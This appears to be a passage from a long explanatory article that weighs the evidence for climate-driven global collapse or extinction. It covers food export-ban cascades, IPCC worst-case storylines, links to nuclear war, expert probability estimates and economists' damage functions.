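The change in scenarios matters more for Steel and colleagues' argument. They argued that global collapse was a real risk this century because the IPCC's very likely ranges for both of its high-emission scenarios included 4 °C. With the 2026 scenarios, the chance of passing 4 °C by 2100 is about 14% if governments repeal their climate policies and 3% if they keep them. The argument can still be made, but it now depends on the climate warming more than expected for a given level of emissions, or on warming after 2100.

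### Shocks in several regions at once

The best evidence for simultaneous shocks comes from the harvest studies described earlier, which find that for most staple crops, the risk of several major producers having bad harvests in the same year is growing. Disasters can also follow one another in the same place. Kemp and colleagues give the example of a cyclone that destroys power lines shortly before a deadly heatwave.

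"Climate Endgame" also compares the areas projected to have an average annual temperature above 29 °C in about 2070 with the countries rated as fragile in a 2021 index. The overlap is large. The paper suggests that a "belt of instability" could form if these countries do not become more stable.

But a state's stability can change a lot in fifty years. A fragility index from 1961 would probably have ranked South Korea badly, since it was poor and had just had a military coup. Libya looked stable a year before its civil war began in 2011. Kemp and colleagues rightly call the index a "necessarily rough proxy". The map shows that hot places are often badly governed today, but it can't show which states will be weak in 2070.

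Burgess and colleagues' objection to SSP3-7.0 also applies to the map, but it changes the timing more than the conclusion. The map assumes 2.8 °C of warming by 2070, which the Medium scenario reaches about 30 years later. The delay would help if poor countries grew richer in that time.

Simultaneous heat isn't enough to bring down civilisation. *Climate Change, Health and Existential Risks to Civilization*, a review of research from 1989 to 2013, concludes that a heatwave is unlikely even to ruin an economy for a decade without "social co-factors" such as conflict. The argument therefore relies heavily on the third premise.

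### How a small harvest loss becomes a large food shortage

Food trade provides the clearest example of a risk cascade. Suppose the world grows 800 million tonnes of wheat a year and trades 200 million, both close to the real figures. Two big exporting countries each grow 80 million tonnes, consume 40 million and sell 40 million abroad. If drought destroys a quarter of both harvests, the world loses 40 million tonnes, or 5% of its wheat.

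If every country ate 5% less wheat, few people would starve. But governments usually look after their own citizens first:

| What exporters do | Fall in world exports | Share of trade lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two exporters feed their own people and sell the rest | 40 million tonnes | 20% |
| They ban exports completely | 80 million tonnes | 40% |
| A third exporter of the same size, with a normal harvest, also bans exports | 120 million tonnes | 60% |

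Drought accounts for only the first 40 million tonnes of the shortfall. The other 80 million tonnes still exist, but the countries that hold them won't sell them.

Now take a country that imports half of its wheat. If its imports fall by 60%, it loses 30% of its supply:

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30

That is about three and a half months of consumption. A country with four months of wheat in storage could get through one such year, but not two in a row. Real shortages would be spread less evenly, because rich importers would outbid poor ones.

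**The price spike of 2007–08.** Wheat also became expensive after Australia's harvest more than halved in 2006 and was poor again in 2007, and exporters such as Argentina and Ukraine restricted sales. India had been importing wheat for its food-ration system, but in October 2007 it limited rice exports to keep more rice at home instead. Vietnam limited its rice exports in early 2008.

The price of Thai rice roughly tripled within about six months, to around $1,000 a tonne, despite a record world rice harvest. The shortage of one crop had spread to another through government policy. The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson later estimated that governments' efforts to protect their own markets caused about 45% of the rise in rice prices and 30% of the rise in wheat prices.

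Protests followed in dozens of countries. In Haiti, which imported most of its rice, riots killed several people in April 2008 and the senate dismissed the prime minister. Rice prices started to fall the next month, after Japan offered to release some of its reserves.

**The price spike of 2010–11.** Russia's wheat harvest fell by about a third in the heatwave of 2010, and the world's fell by about 5%, as in the example above. Russia banned wheat exports in August. In September, Mozambique's government raised the price of bread, and more than ten people died in the riots that followed. The government restored the bread subsidy within days.

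Egypt's uprising, which began the following January, is a less certain case. The government had kept the price of a subsidised loaf at 5 piastres since 1989, so bread remained cheap for many poor Egyptians while other food got more expensive. Corruption, police violence and the revolution in Tunisia were probably more important causes.

Both spikes also had causes besides weather and export bans. Expensive oil raised the cost of fertiliser and transport, and the United States was turning a growing share of its maize into fuel.

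Both cascades stopped well short of collapse. High prices encouraged farmers to plant more, the weather improved, and Russia lifted its ban in July 2011. The UN's food agency at first estimated that more than a billion people were hungry in 2009, but later revised its method and found no jump in hunger. The two price spikes are good evidence that a 5% loss can cause riots far away, but not that riots in importing countries can bring down the states that grow most of the food.

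In a warmer world, relief might not come so quickly. If the next harvest also failed, importing countries would face a second year with empty granaries, and exporters would have more reason to keep their bans. Kemp and colleagues propose adapting existing models of complex systems and testing them against shocks like this, including food export bans.

### Finance and migration

There is less evidence that climate damage would spread through finance. Kemp and colleagues note that economists have written far more about the average cost of warming than about the chance of a global financial crisis. Insurers could plausibly stop covering flood-prone coasts, causing house prices there to fall and banks that lent against those houses to fail. Losses could then spread to countries that had no floods.

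The financial crisis of 2007–08 is a reasonable model for how losses spread, but a poor one for collapse. World output shrank by less than 2% in 2009 and grew again in 2010. Central banks could rescue lenders by creating money because the factories and farms were undamaged, but creating money can't replace a lost harvest.

On migration, Steel and colleagues point to the growth of right-wing populism in Europe after Syrian refugees arrived. More than a million people applied for asylum in the European Union in 2015. No European state came close to failing, but the political reaction shows how a collapse in one country can make others less willing to cooperate. The example is weaker evidence about climate change, because the drought's role in Syria's war is disputed.

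### The IPCC's worst-case storyline

*Impacts of 1.5°C of Global Warming on Natural and Human Systems*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2018 special report, uses three storylines of the century, one each from the best, middle and worst cases, to describe how these pressures might combine. The IPCC's infographic *Worlds Apart* (2020), produced with two of the lead authors, summarises the storylines.

In the worst-case storyline, governments fail to strengthen their policies as the world reaches 1.5 °C of warming by 2030. Several catastrophic years follow in the 2030s, with major heatwaves on every continent and deadly ones in the tropics. Support for the Paris Agreement fades, and when countries do act, they fail to coordinate.

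Later in the century, a hurricane destroys much of Miami. Severe drought ruins crops in the Mediterranean, eastern Europe, Russia, southern Australia and the American Great Plains. Food prices rise and more people starve. Some countries become "dysfunctional", major conflicts break out and many people flee their homes. By 2100, warming has reached 3 °C and is still rising, poverty is at a record high and life expectancy has fallen.

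In the middle storyline, warming peaks at 2 °C before falling, and some African countries have long famines. The best storyline, with warming held to about 1.5 °C, still includes frequent deadly heatwaves in tropical cities.

The worst case contains most of the steps in the argument for collapse, and they occur at 3 °C of warming instead of 4 °C. The outcome is between what Steel and colleagues call local collapse and a broken world, since some countries stop functioning but others survive. It is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the IPCC chose a few of many possible storylines and gave them no probabilities. Its scientists evidently considered such a sequence of events plausible enough to publish, but they didn't show that it was likely.

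### War between nuclear powers

Nuclear war is the most important link in the argument, because it could kill billions of people within a few years. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp cites an estimate of more than five billion casualties from a full-scale war. Most would starve because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that even a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people this way.

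There is little evidence that warming would make such a war more likely. Kemp and colleagues marked the capitals of nuclear-armed states on their map of heat and fragility, but being hot and having nuclear weapons doesn't make a country more likely to use them. They also raise the possibility of "warm wars", in which great powers fight over climate damage, the remaining carbon budget or attempts to cool the planet. Statistical research on climate and conflict can't show whether warming makes such wars more likely, because it mainly covers violence within countries.

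Halstead thinks the most plausible route begins with damaged harvests, which cause civil conflict, which then leads to conflict with other states. Some evidence supports the last step, since countries in civil conflict are more likely to get into military disputes abroad. He finds it hard to see warming as an important cause of war between the United States and either Russia or China. He thinks war between India and Pakistan, or India and China, is more plausible, but that other causes matter much more there too.

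Recent events on the Indus partly support Halstead. Pakistan irrigates most of its crops from the river and its tributaries, several of which flow through India first. A 1960 treaty on sharing the water survived three wars, but India suspended it in April 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. The next month, the two countries attacked each other with missiles and drones. Terrorism rather than drought set off the crisis, but suspending the treaty was one of the first ways India put pressure on Pakistan, and the threat to Pakistan's water would be more serious if the river became less reliable.

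Attempts to cool the planet might also cause conflict. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could lower temperatures quickly, but it might change the monsoon. In the IPCC's worst-case storyline, talks about doing this drag on without agreement. If one country went ahead anyway and a neighbour's rains then failed, the neighbour might blame the spraying whether or not it was the cause. Kemp and colleagues also warn of termination shock, in which the spraying stops suddenly and the warming it had masked arrives within a few years. A war could trigger this by interrupting the spraying.

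Even a weak influence on nuclear war would matter because the consequences are so large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a large nuclear war this century is 10% without further warming, and that warming raises it by a tenth:

10% × 0.1 = 1 percentage point

That extra 1% could easily be larger than the risk of global collapse from food shortages alone. But nobody knows either number, and warming's effect on the risk of war might be close to zero. Halstead argues that anyone worried about a war between the great powers would do more good by working directly on relations between them. He may well be right about priorities, but that doesn't show that warming adds nothing to the danger.

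### Whether societies would recover faster than the damage accumulates

Halstead's main argument against collapse is that the world is getting richer faster than warming is likely to make it poorer. He expects income per person to rise by several hundred per cent by 2100. Models that add up the damage in different sectors put the cost of 4 °C of warming at about 5% of world output. Others, which estimate the effect of temperature on whole economies, find losses of around 25%. Halstead trusts the first kind more, but even the higher figure would leave most people better off than now. If income tripled and the world then lost a quarter of it, people would still be more than twice as rich as today:

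3 × 0.75 = 2.25

Burgess and colleagues make the same point with different figures. They cite damage of 2 to 15% of world output in 2100 under SSP2-4.5 and note that income per person more than doubles in most countries even in SSP3, the storyline with the slowest growth. Kemp and colleagues reply that these economic models have well-known flaws, so relying on their likely outcomes is poor risk management. They think climate policy should work like insurance, which people buy against disasters they don't expect to happen.

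Economic output is in fact a poor measure of the danger. Agriculture makes up about 4% of the world economy, so losing 24% of the harvest would directly reduce output by only about 1% at today's prices:

0.04 × 0.24 ≈ 0.01

But the other 96% of the economy can't replace food. Halstead also acknowledges that his preferred models leave out tipping points, conflict and possible effects on long-term growth. Those are the main routes to collapse, so a low estimate from such a model can't rule collapse out.

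The resilience case also has support beyond these models. Halstead reports that food consumption per person would still be higher than today at 4 °C, because crop yields keep improving. Wealth also pays for sea walls, air conditioning and imported grain, and rich countries have so far coped with extreme weather much better than poor ones. But some countries may never get rich. Halstead notes that many poor countries have hardly ever had sustained improvements in living standards, and that warming could leave a significant fraction of them worse off than today.

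Much of the damage would also happen slowly. Halstead expects the sea to rise by about 75 cm this century, which gives cities decades to build defences or move. Steel and colleagues accept this point and criticise research on collapse for ignoring cities that kept the sea out as their land sank. However, cities would have much less time to prepare for a sudden shock such as an export ban.

Societies have recovered from very large disasters. China's grain harvest fell by more than a quarter between 1958 and 1960, largely because of government policy, and the famine killed tens of millions of people. The state survived, and by 1966 the harvest was bigger than in 1958. England's population didn't return to its level before the Black Death until the seventeenth century, but the country was never without a government for long.

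These recoveries usually depended on places that had escaped the disaster. China began buying wheat from Canada and Australia in 1961, and American aid helped rebuild western Europe after the Second World War. In a global collapse, no country would be left to sell the wheat or send the aid. The historical record is therefore good evidence that most countries would recover from separate shocks, but weaker evidence that they would recover if all the big exporters were in trouble.

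How often the shocks come also matters. Suppose a country needs five years to recover from a major food crisis. If the chance of another one is 7% a year, there is a 30% chance that it will arrive before the country has recovered. At 20% a year, the chance rises to 67%:

1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 0.30

1 − 0.80⁵ ≈ 0.67

Countries would learn from each crisis, for instance by storing more grain, so this somewhat exaggerates the danger. But it shows how damage could build up faster than countries recover, even if no single crisis were unprecedented.

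Both sides agree that rebuilding after some other catastrophe would be harder in a hotter world. Kemp and colleagues call this a "latent risk", one that stays dormant until conditions change. Halstead reaches the same conclusion about recovery from a pandemic or nuclear war. Survivors might have to farm with few machines and little fertiliser, in a climate unlike the one in which people developed agriculture.

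### What "non-negligible" means

Steel and colleagues conclude that there is "no solid basis at present" for dismissing a broken world or global collapse as too unlikely to take seriously. They don't estimate the probability of either outcome. Their conclusion justifies research but doesn't show how likely either outcome is.

Kemp and colleagues offered a number in their reply to Burgess. They divided the risk into five layers: emissions, the climate's response, the resulting impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophic outcome, they wrote, the chance of catastrophe somewhere in the chain is still 5%:

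1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a bad outcome in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. Very high emissions would do little harm if the climate were insensitive to them, and fragile societies need a shock before they collapse. If a catastrophe required a 1% outcome in all five layers, and the layers were independent, its probability would be one in ten billion. That estimate is far too low, because trouble in one layer makes trouble in others more likely, and moderately bad outcomes in several layers might be enough.

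A better method is to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, then multiply. Suppose there is a 30% chance of 3 °C of warming, a 30% chance that this causes severe shocks in several regions at once, a 30% chance that they spread around the world, and a 10% chance that societies then fail to recover:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 ≈ 0.3%

Doubling each of these guesses raises the answer to about 4%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out routes to collapse at lower temperatures. But it shows how reasonable people who disagree only modestly about each step can disagree widely about the conclusion.

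The evidence is also stronger for the early steps in the chain than for the last. Warming of 3 °C is quite likely on current policies, and food shocks have already spread across borders, but there is hardly any direct evidence that the remaining functioning states would also fail. Local collapse is therefore a well-supported risk and a broken world is a plausible one, while global collapse from climate damage alone is still mostly speculation. A nuclear war could cause global collapse much more quickly, but warming would then be only one of the causes.

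### Whether attention to worst cases misleads people

*Climate Endgame* called for research, and its critics mainly disputed whether that research would help. Kemp and colleagues proposed four lines of work: extreme climate states, causes of mass death, the fragility of societies, and an "integrated catastrophe assessment" to combine them. The same journal, *PNAS*, published four critical letters in October and November 2022, each with a reply.

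Burgess and colleagues agreed that scientists should study catastrophic scenarios but thought these scenarios already got too much attention. RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 accounted for about half of all scenario mentions in the impact volumes of the two latest IPCC assessments. Kemp and colleagues answered that counting scenarios is a bad way to measure research on catastrophe. They cited text-mining studies that found too little coverage of high warming relative to its likelihood.

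Kemp and colleagues have the stronger argument, because scientists can overuse an extreme emissions scenario and still neglect extreme outcomes. For example, the study of fish catches in the 2050s described earlier used RCP8.5 but did not examine mass death or state failure.

Burgess and colleagues also warn that apocalyptic predictions can lead to terrible policies. Fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to China's one-child policy, which they say caused up to 100 million coerced abortions. They also cite Sri Lanka's 2021 ban on synthetic fertiliser, which was motivated by concern about pollution and worsened an agricultural and economic crisis. In an international survey of young people, 45% said thoughts about climate change harmed their daily lives.

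These are real harms, but they don't show that careful research on collapse would cause more of them. Sri Lanka was also running short of foreign currency to pay for imported fertiliser. Kemp and colleagues gave the counterexample of 1980s research on nuclear winter, which encouraged disarmament. They added that false reassurance can lead to bad policy too.

Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney-Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, feared that the research would make climate change seem unsolvable and discourage people from acting. They wanted to prioritise practical projects in communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people, which are small enough for trust but large enough to make a difference. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, welcomed the projects but found no strong evidence that discussing extreme risks causes fatalism. Studies comparing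 hopeful and fearful messages have mixed results, and one found that worry was the best single predictor of support for climate policy. This correlation doesn't show that worry increases support, since people who already support such policies may worry more.

J. B. Ruhl and Robin Craig wanted an independent scientific agency, similar to the US Geological Survey, rather than the IPCC to assess extreme risks. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Ruhl and Craig*, agreed that the IPCC is slow and that its need for consensus weakens its conclusions. But they thought a body tied to one government would lack international legitimacy. They also rejected developing harsh measures, such as forced relocation, without democratic consent.

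Ilan Kelman pointed to older research on disasters and said *Climate Endgame* used ideas such as tipping points uncritically. In *Reply to Kelman*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) agreed that the field has a long history but said that little of its research deals with human extinction. They defended tipping points as a well-researched idea.

Steel and colleagues suggest studying collapse and successful adaptation together, to guard against what they call "doom-saying bias". A study of food riots, for example, would also cover importing countries that had no riots. Such comparisons could show which policies stop a cascade.

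Kemp and colleagues had asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change. The panel planned only one special report for its current assessment cycle, and chose cities as the subject.

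## How likely experts think extinction or collapse is, and what their claims rest on

The few people who have estimated the risk think climate change is very unlikely to end humanity. Their figures, all personal judgements, range from less than one in a million for extinction caused directly by heat, hunger or flooding to one in 100 if climate change makes other dangers such as war more likely. Well-known warnings of billions of deaths are harder to defend, because most of them assume more or faster warming than current policies are likely to cause. Economists' reassuring estimates are weak for a different reason: the models behind them can't represent a collapse.

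### The published probabilities

Most of the estimates concern existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse that people never recover from. A disaster that killed half of humanity wouldn't count if the survivors eventually rebuilt. So someone can think existential catastrophe is extremely unlikely and still worry about billions of deaths.

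The best-known figure comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000 over the next century in *The Precipice* (2020). His total for all causes was 1 in 6. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview about the book, Ord says he knows of no plausible way for warming to cause extinction or permanent collapse. Even in models with about 20 °C of warming, substantial areas stayed habitable. Most of the 1 in 1,000 is an allowance for mechanisms that scientists may have missed. He cites nuclear winter as a precedent, because nobody identified it until the early 1980s, although nuclear weapons had existed since 1945.

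Ord considered one or two doublings of carbon dioxide, with 1.5 to 4.5 °C of warming per doubling, which gives a range of 1.5 to 9 °C. The IPCC has since narrowed its likely range for warming per doubling, known as climate sensitivity, to 2.5–4 °C. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord accepts that this change and lower expected emissions have reduced the existential risk, but he gives no new estimate. He also places the world between RCP2.6 and RCP4.5, which is a little optimistic because current policies lead to slightly more warming than RCP4.5.

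*Climate change*, a guide by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives the lowest figure for direct risk. It puts the chance that climate change directly causes extinction below 1 in 1,000,000 and the indirect risk at about 1 in 10,000, without stating a period. According to the guide, burning all recoverable fossil fuels would probably warm the world by about 7 °C, or by 13 °C in the worst case, in which low clouds also break up. At 13 °C, people could no longer work outdoors in the tropics for most of the year, but they could still live and grow food in cooler places. One expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted guessed that hundreds of millions would die.

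Ord's estimate of the direct risk is 1,000 times 80,000 Hours' estimate of one in a million, largely because Ord allows for surprises while 80,000 Hours expects them mostly to cancel out. 80,000 Hours reasons that several lines of evidence about climate sensitivity agree and are unlikely to be biased in the same direction. That argument works for temperature but much less well for harvests, trade and politics, where no comparable evidence exists. One in a million is also an extraordinarily confident estimate for conditions that no human society has experienced, so Ord's higher estimate is easier to defend.

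Halstead, who made the case for resilience described earlier, built several models of direct extinction and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time. His best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe is also about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. He assumed that current policies would most likely lead to 2.7 °C of warming, with a 5% chance of 4 °C and well under a 1% chance of 6 °C. His odds of 4 °C are slightly higher than the more recent estimates.

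In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people predict events, ran a forecasting tournament for specialists in global risks and for "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 9%.

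Those are totals for all causes. The forecasters gave separate figures for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, but not for climate change. The superforecasters' medians for extinction were 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.01% for engineered pathogens, which add up to less than half of their 1% total. The rest can't be assigned to climate change, because medians from separate questions don't have to add up to the median for the total.

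| Estimate | Event | Direct risk | Indirect risk | Period | Warming considered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord | existential catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | next century | 1.5–9 °C, or more with strong feedbacks |
| Halstead | extinction (direct), existential catastrophe (indirect) | at most about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | all time for direct risk, not stated for indirect | most likely 2.7 °C, 5% chance of 4 °C |
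| 80,000 Hours | extinction | below 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | not stated | up to 13 °C |
| Forecasting Research Institute | extinction from any cause | no climate figure | no climate figure | by 2100 | not specified |

None of these numbers is the probability of a global collapse from which people later recover. 80,000 Hours comes closest, judging more than a billion deaths "extremely unlikely" even in the worst 1% of scenarios. It expects any such toll to build up gradually, perhaps over a century. A billion deaths would be about 12% of today's population, but spread over a century they would hardly count as a global catastrophe.

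### Climate change as a risk factor

Ord distinguishes an existential risk, which could destroy humanity's future by itself, from a risk factor, which makes other dangers worse. The size of a risk factor is the difference it makes to the total:

risk factor = total risk now − total risk if the factor disappeared

Ord thinks that removing any chance of war between great powers would cut his total existential risk estimate of 1 in 6 by about a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points. His rough guess for climate change's contribution is between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. These contributions can overlap. If warming matters mainly because it makes war more likely, removing either one would remove some of the same risk, and adding the two figures would count that risk twice.

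Ord expects warming to work mainly by straining governments and relations between them, which would leave less capacity for other problems. It could also spread tropical diseases. But he doubts that combinations of unlikely disasters add much. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change, which would make extinction from a natural pandemic ten times as likely. Ord puts that pandemic risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, so the increase would be 9 in 10,000:

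0.05 × 0.0009 = 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000

Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about 3%. If ordinary climate change instead raised a risk of that size by a tenth, it would add 0.3 percentage points, nearly 70 times as much. So the size of the original risk can matter more than the proportion by which warming raises it.

Estimates of this indirect effect vary even more than those of direct risk. The top of Ord's range is 1,000 times Halstead's best guess. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide, illustrates the reasoning with nuclear war. He supposes that climate change is responsible for a 1% chance of such a war and gets an existential risk below 1 in 100,000, which implies that fewer than one nuclear war in 1,000 would end humanity.

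This calculation explains much of the disagreement between people who call the risk tiny and people who find it alarming. A 1% chance of nuclear war, which could kill billions, becomes 1 in 100,000 only after someone multiplies it by the small chance that nobody recovers. Halstead and 80,000 Hours do this because they care most about the very long-term future. A government planning for the next fifty years would have good reason to use the 1% figure.

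### Forecasts that nobody can check

Nobody can test a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction the way they can test a forecaster's 30% chance of rain, by checking whether it rains on about three in ten such days. For natural dangers such as supervolcanoes, there is at least a long record. Ord takes humans' survival for about 2,000 centuries as evidence that natural risks are below about 1 in 2,000 per century. But that record provides little evidence about warming that may be faster than any before it.

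The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well. Their short-range accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's forecasts of extinction, where their medians differ by a factor of six. The two groups also spent months trying to persuade each other, with money as an incentive, but few participants changed their minds.

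The wording of a question can also change people's estimates. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave risks about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. Specialists are probably less affected by wording, but nobody has shown by how much.

The published estimates aren't independent of one another, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from unconnected people. Ord, Halstead and 80,000 Hours all belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good, and they read and comment on each other's work. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended one of the movement's meetups.

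Ord warns in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that his numbers show only the right order of magnitude. Such estimates may not be even that accurate. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours guide, quoted in a comment on *Climate change problem profile*, gave an indirect risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the present figure. Halstead acknowledges the danger of false precision but argues that people who refuse to use numbers still make the same judgements, only less clearly. He is right that numbers make it easier to see where people disagree. They are also useful for showing that direct extinction is very unlikely, but they can't establish whether the indirect risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

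### Where four alarming claims come from

Many more people have heard that climate change could kill billions than have heard of any of these estimates. Four publications account for much of this:

- "The Uninhabitable Earth", a 2017 article in *New York* magazine by the journalist David Wallace-Wells
- a 2019 paper by David Spratt and Ian Dunlop for the Breakthrough National Centre for Climate Restoration, an Australian think tank
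- a 2023 paper by Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt, which predicts a billion deaths
- a report for the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the British professional body for people who calculate insurance and pension risks, by Trust, Saye and colleagues (2025), in *Planetary Solvency*.

The table compares the warming in each with the warming now expected by the same date. The figures for 2050 extend the recent trend.

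| Claim | Warming assumed | Warming now expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wallace-Wells: parts of the Earth close to uninhabitable | 4 °C, and perhaps 8 °C, by about 2100 | 2.5–3 °C |
| Spratt and Dunlop: lethal heat for 55% of humanity | 3 °C by 2050 | 2.1–2.2 °C |
| Pearce and Parncutt: a billion deaths | 2 °C this century | 2 °C in the 2040s |
| Trust and colleagues: more than 4 billion deaths | 3 °C by 2050 | 2.1–2.2 °C |

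In "The Uninhabitable Earth", Wallace-Wells wrote that he was describing where the planet was heading without aggressive action. He took his central figure of 4 °C from the IPCC's high-emissions projections. His 8 °C figure is probably 7.8 °C rounded up, the top of a range in the IPCC's 2014 report. That figure assumes very high emissions and an unusually strong climate response. The article also mentioned the heat at 11 or 12 °C of warming, though he said the world almost certainly wouldn't get that hot this century.

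Wallace-Wells used a rule that grain yields fall by 10% for each degree of warming, so 5 °C would halve the grain supply. This leaves out most of what farmers might do to adapt. On a current-policy path, warming would rise from today's 1.4 °C to 2.8 °C, and the same rule gives yields about 14% lower than if the world warmed no further. His estimate that warming would reduce average incomes by 23% came from a study that used RCP8.5.

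Without RCP8.5, the article describes an outcome with a few per cent chance of happening this century rather than the expected future. Deadly heat in the Persian Gulf and South Asia remains, as do serious crop losses. Wallace-Wells has changed his view, writing in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2022 that expected warming had fallen by almost half in five years, largely because renewable energy had become cheap.

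Spratt and Dunlop's scenario in the Breakthrough paper doesn't use RCP8.5, so replacing RCP8.5 makes no difference to it. They assumed emissions would peak in 2030 and then decline. They took 2.4 °C of warming by 2050 from an earlier study and added 0.6 °C for feedbacks they thought climate models understated. The total of 3 °C is higher than RCP8.5's central projection for 2046–2065, which was about 2.6 °C. Warming from 1.4 °C in 2025 to 3 °C in 2050 would require a rate of 0.64 °C per decade, more than twice the present rate.

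Spratt and Dunlop were also wrong to describe lethal heat as beyond the limit of human survival. Their claim appears to come from work by Camilo Mora and colleagues, who identified the combinations of heat and humidity in which people had died during past heatwaves. By that measure, about 30% of humanity was already exposed to deadly conditions for at least 20 days a year around 2000, and nearly all of those people survived.

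News reports focused on the phrase "a high likelihood of human civilisation coming to an end", which Spratt and Dunlop applied to high-end scenarios without a supporting calculation. Only their general advice, that security planners should examine bad cases as well as likely ones, still applies on a current-policy path.

**A billion deaths.** Pearce and Parncutt used a "1,000-tonne rule", by which burning 1,000 tonnes of carbon causes one future death. Parncutt had derived it from two round numbers. Burning a trillion tonnes of carbon causes about 2 °C of warming, and he judged that 2 °C would kill roughly a billion people over about a century:

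1,000,000,000,000 tonnes / 1,000,000,000 deaths = 1,000 tonnes per death

The rule therefore can't be evidence for the billion deaths, because that figure is one of its inputs. Parncutt chose it as a plausible order of magnitude after considering hunger, disease, heat and conflict, without modelling how people would adapt. The claim assumes only 2 °C of warming, so the retirement of RCP8.5 doesn't affect it.

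A rough comparison suggests that heat alone would kill far fewer than a billion people. The study of heat deaths discussed earlier found a burden equivalent to about 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year at 2.4 °C of warming. With 8.3 billion people, that is about 1.2 million deaths a year, or 120 million over a century at the same rate. Famine, disease and war would have to kill more than seven times as many people as heat to bring the total to a billion. That could happen if trade or governments broke down, but 2 °C of warming wouldn't be enough by itself.

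Another version of the claim came from a misheard quotation. In 2019 *The Guardian* quoted the climate scientist Johan Rockström as doubting that a world 4 °C warmer could support "a billion people or even half of that". Six months later the paper corrected "a billion" to "eight billion", but by then campaigners had cited the original as evidence that most of humanity would die. The corrected version is still alarming, but it was an interview remark about 4 °C of warming, not a study's finding.

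In the actuaries' report, Trust and colleagues included a table that ranks possible disasters from "limited" to "extreme". The extreme row lists 3 °C or more by 2050, the loss of at least half of world output, and more than 4 billion deaths. The row only defines what would count as extreme on each scale, and they describe the table as "not a prediction or central scenario". *The Guardian* nevertheless reported the deaths as a possible result of the warming. Trust and colleagues didn't assess mortality, because they found very little research on it.

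They did contribute to the confusion by rating extreme warming by 2050 as "possible" to "likely", which means a 40 to 90% chance on their own scale. Read literally, this gives 3 °C within 25 years about an even chance or higher, which mainstream climate projections do not support.

The warning of a 50% loss of world output between 2070 and 2090 came from an earlier actuarial paper that used a reverse stress test. In this method, an insurer imagines that it has failed and works backwards to find possible causes. This is good for finding weaknesses, but it can't show how likely the failure is. In a summary, IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* says the economy "could face" this loss unless governments act immediately, which makes it sound like a forecast.

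Trust and colleagues have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on these figures. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a loss expected once in 200 years, while commonly used carbon budgets carry a 50% chance of missing their temperature target. The comparison is imperfect, because exceeding a target isn't the same as ruin, but it is fair to ask why governments plan around the middle of the range of outcomes.

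### How a damage function works

Economists usually estimate the cost of warming with a damage function, an equation that converts temperature into a percentage of lost output. The most influential one belongs to DICE, a model by William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize in 2018 for this work. The 2016 version is:

D = 0.00236 × T²

D is the share of world output lost and T is the warming in °C. At 3 °C, T² is 9 and the loss is 2.1%. If the world would otherwise produce $400 trillion in 2100, climate change would cost it about $8.5 trillion that year. At 6 °C the loss is 8.5%, or $34 trillion. (The 2023 version of DICE is more pessimistic and gives 3.1% at 3 °C.)

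There is little evidence for the equation's coefficient, 0.00236. Trust and colleagues note that an early estimate of this kind excluded 87% of the economy because it assumed warming would hardly affect those sectors. That assumption is hard to believe if factories lose power or workers can't get food. The estimates also come mostly from studies of modest warming, and the equation extrapolates from these to higher temperatures.

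The shape of the curve matters most for collapse. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed an alternative in 2012 that is close to Nordhaus's at low temperatures but rises steeply later:

| Warming | Output lost in DICE-2016 | Output lost with Weitzman's function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 3% |
| 4 °C | 3.8% | 9% |
| 6 °C | 8.5% | 50% |
| 12 °C | 34% | 99% |

No data can show which column is right at 6 or 12 °C, because no modern economy has experienced such warming. Weitzman chose the 50% and 99% figures as plausible guesses. But a loss of only 34% at 12 °C is very hard to believe, since much of the land where people now live would sometimes be too hot for them to survive outdoors.

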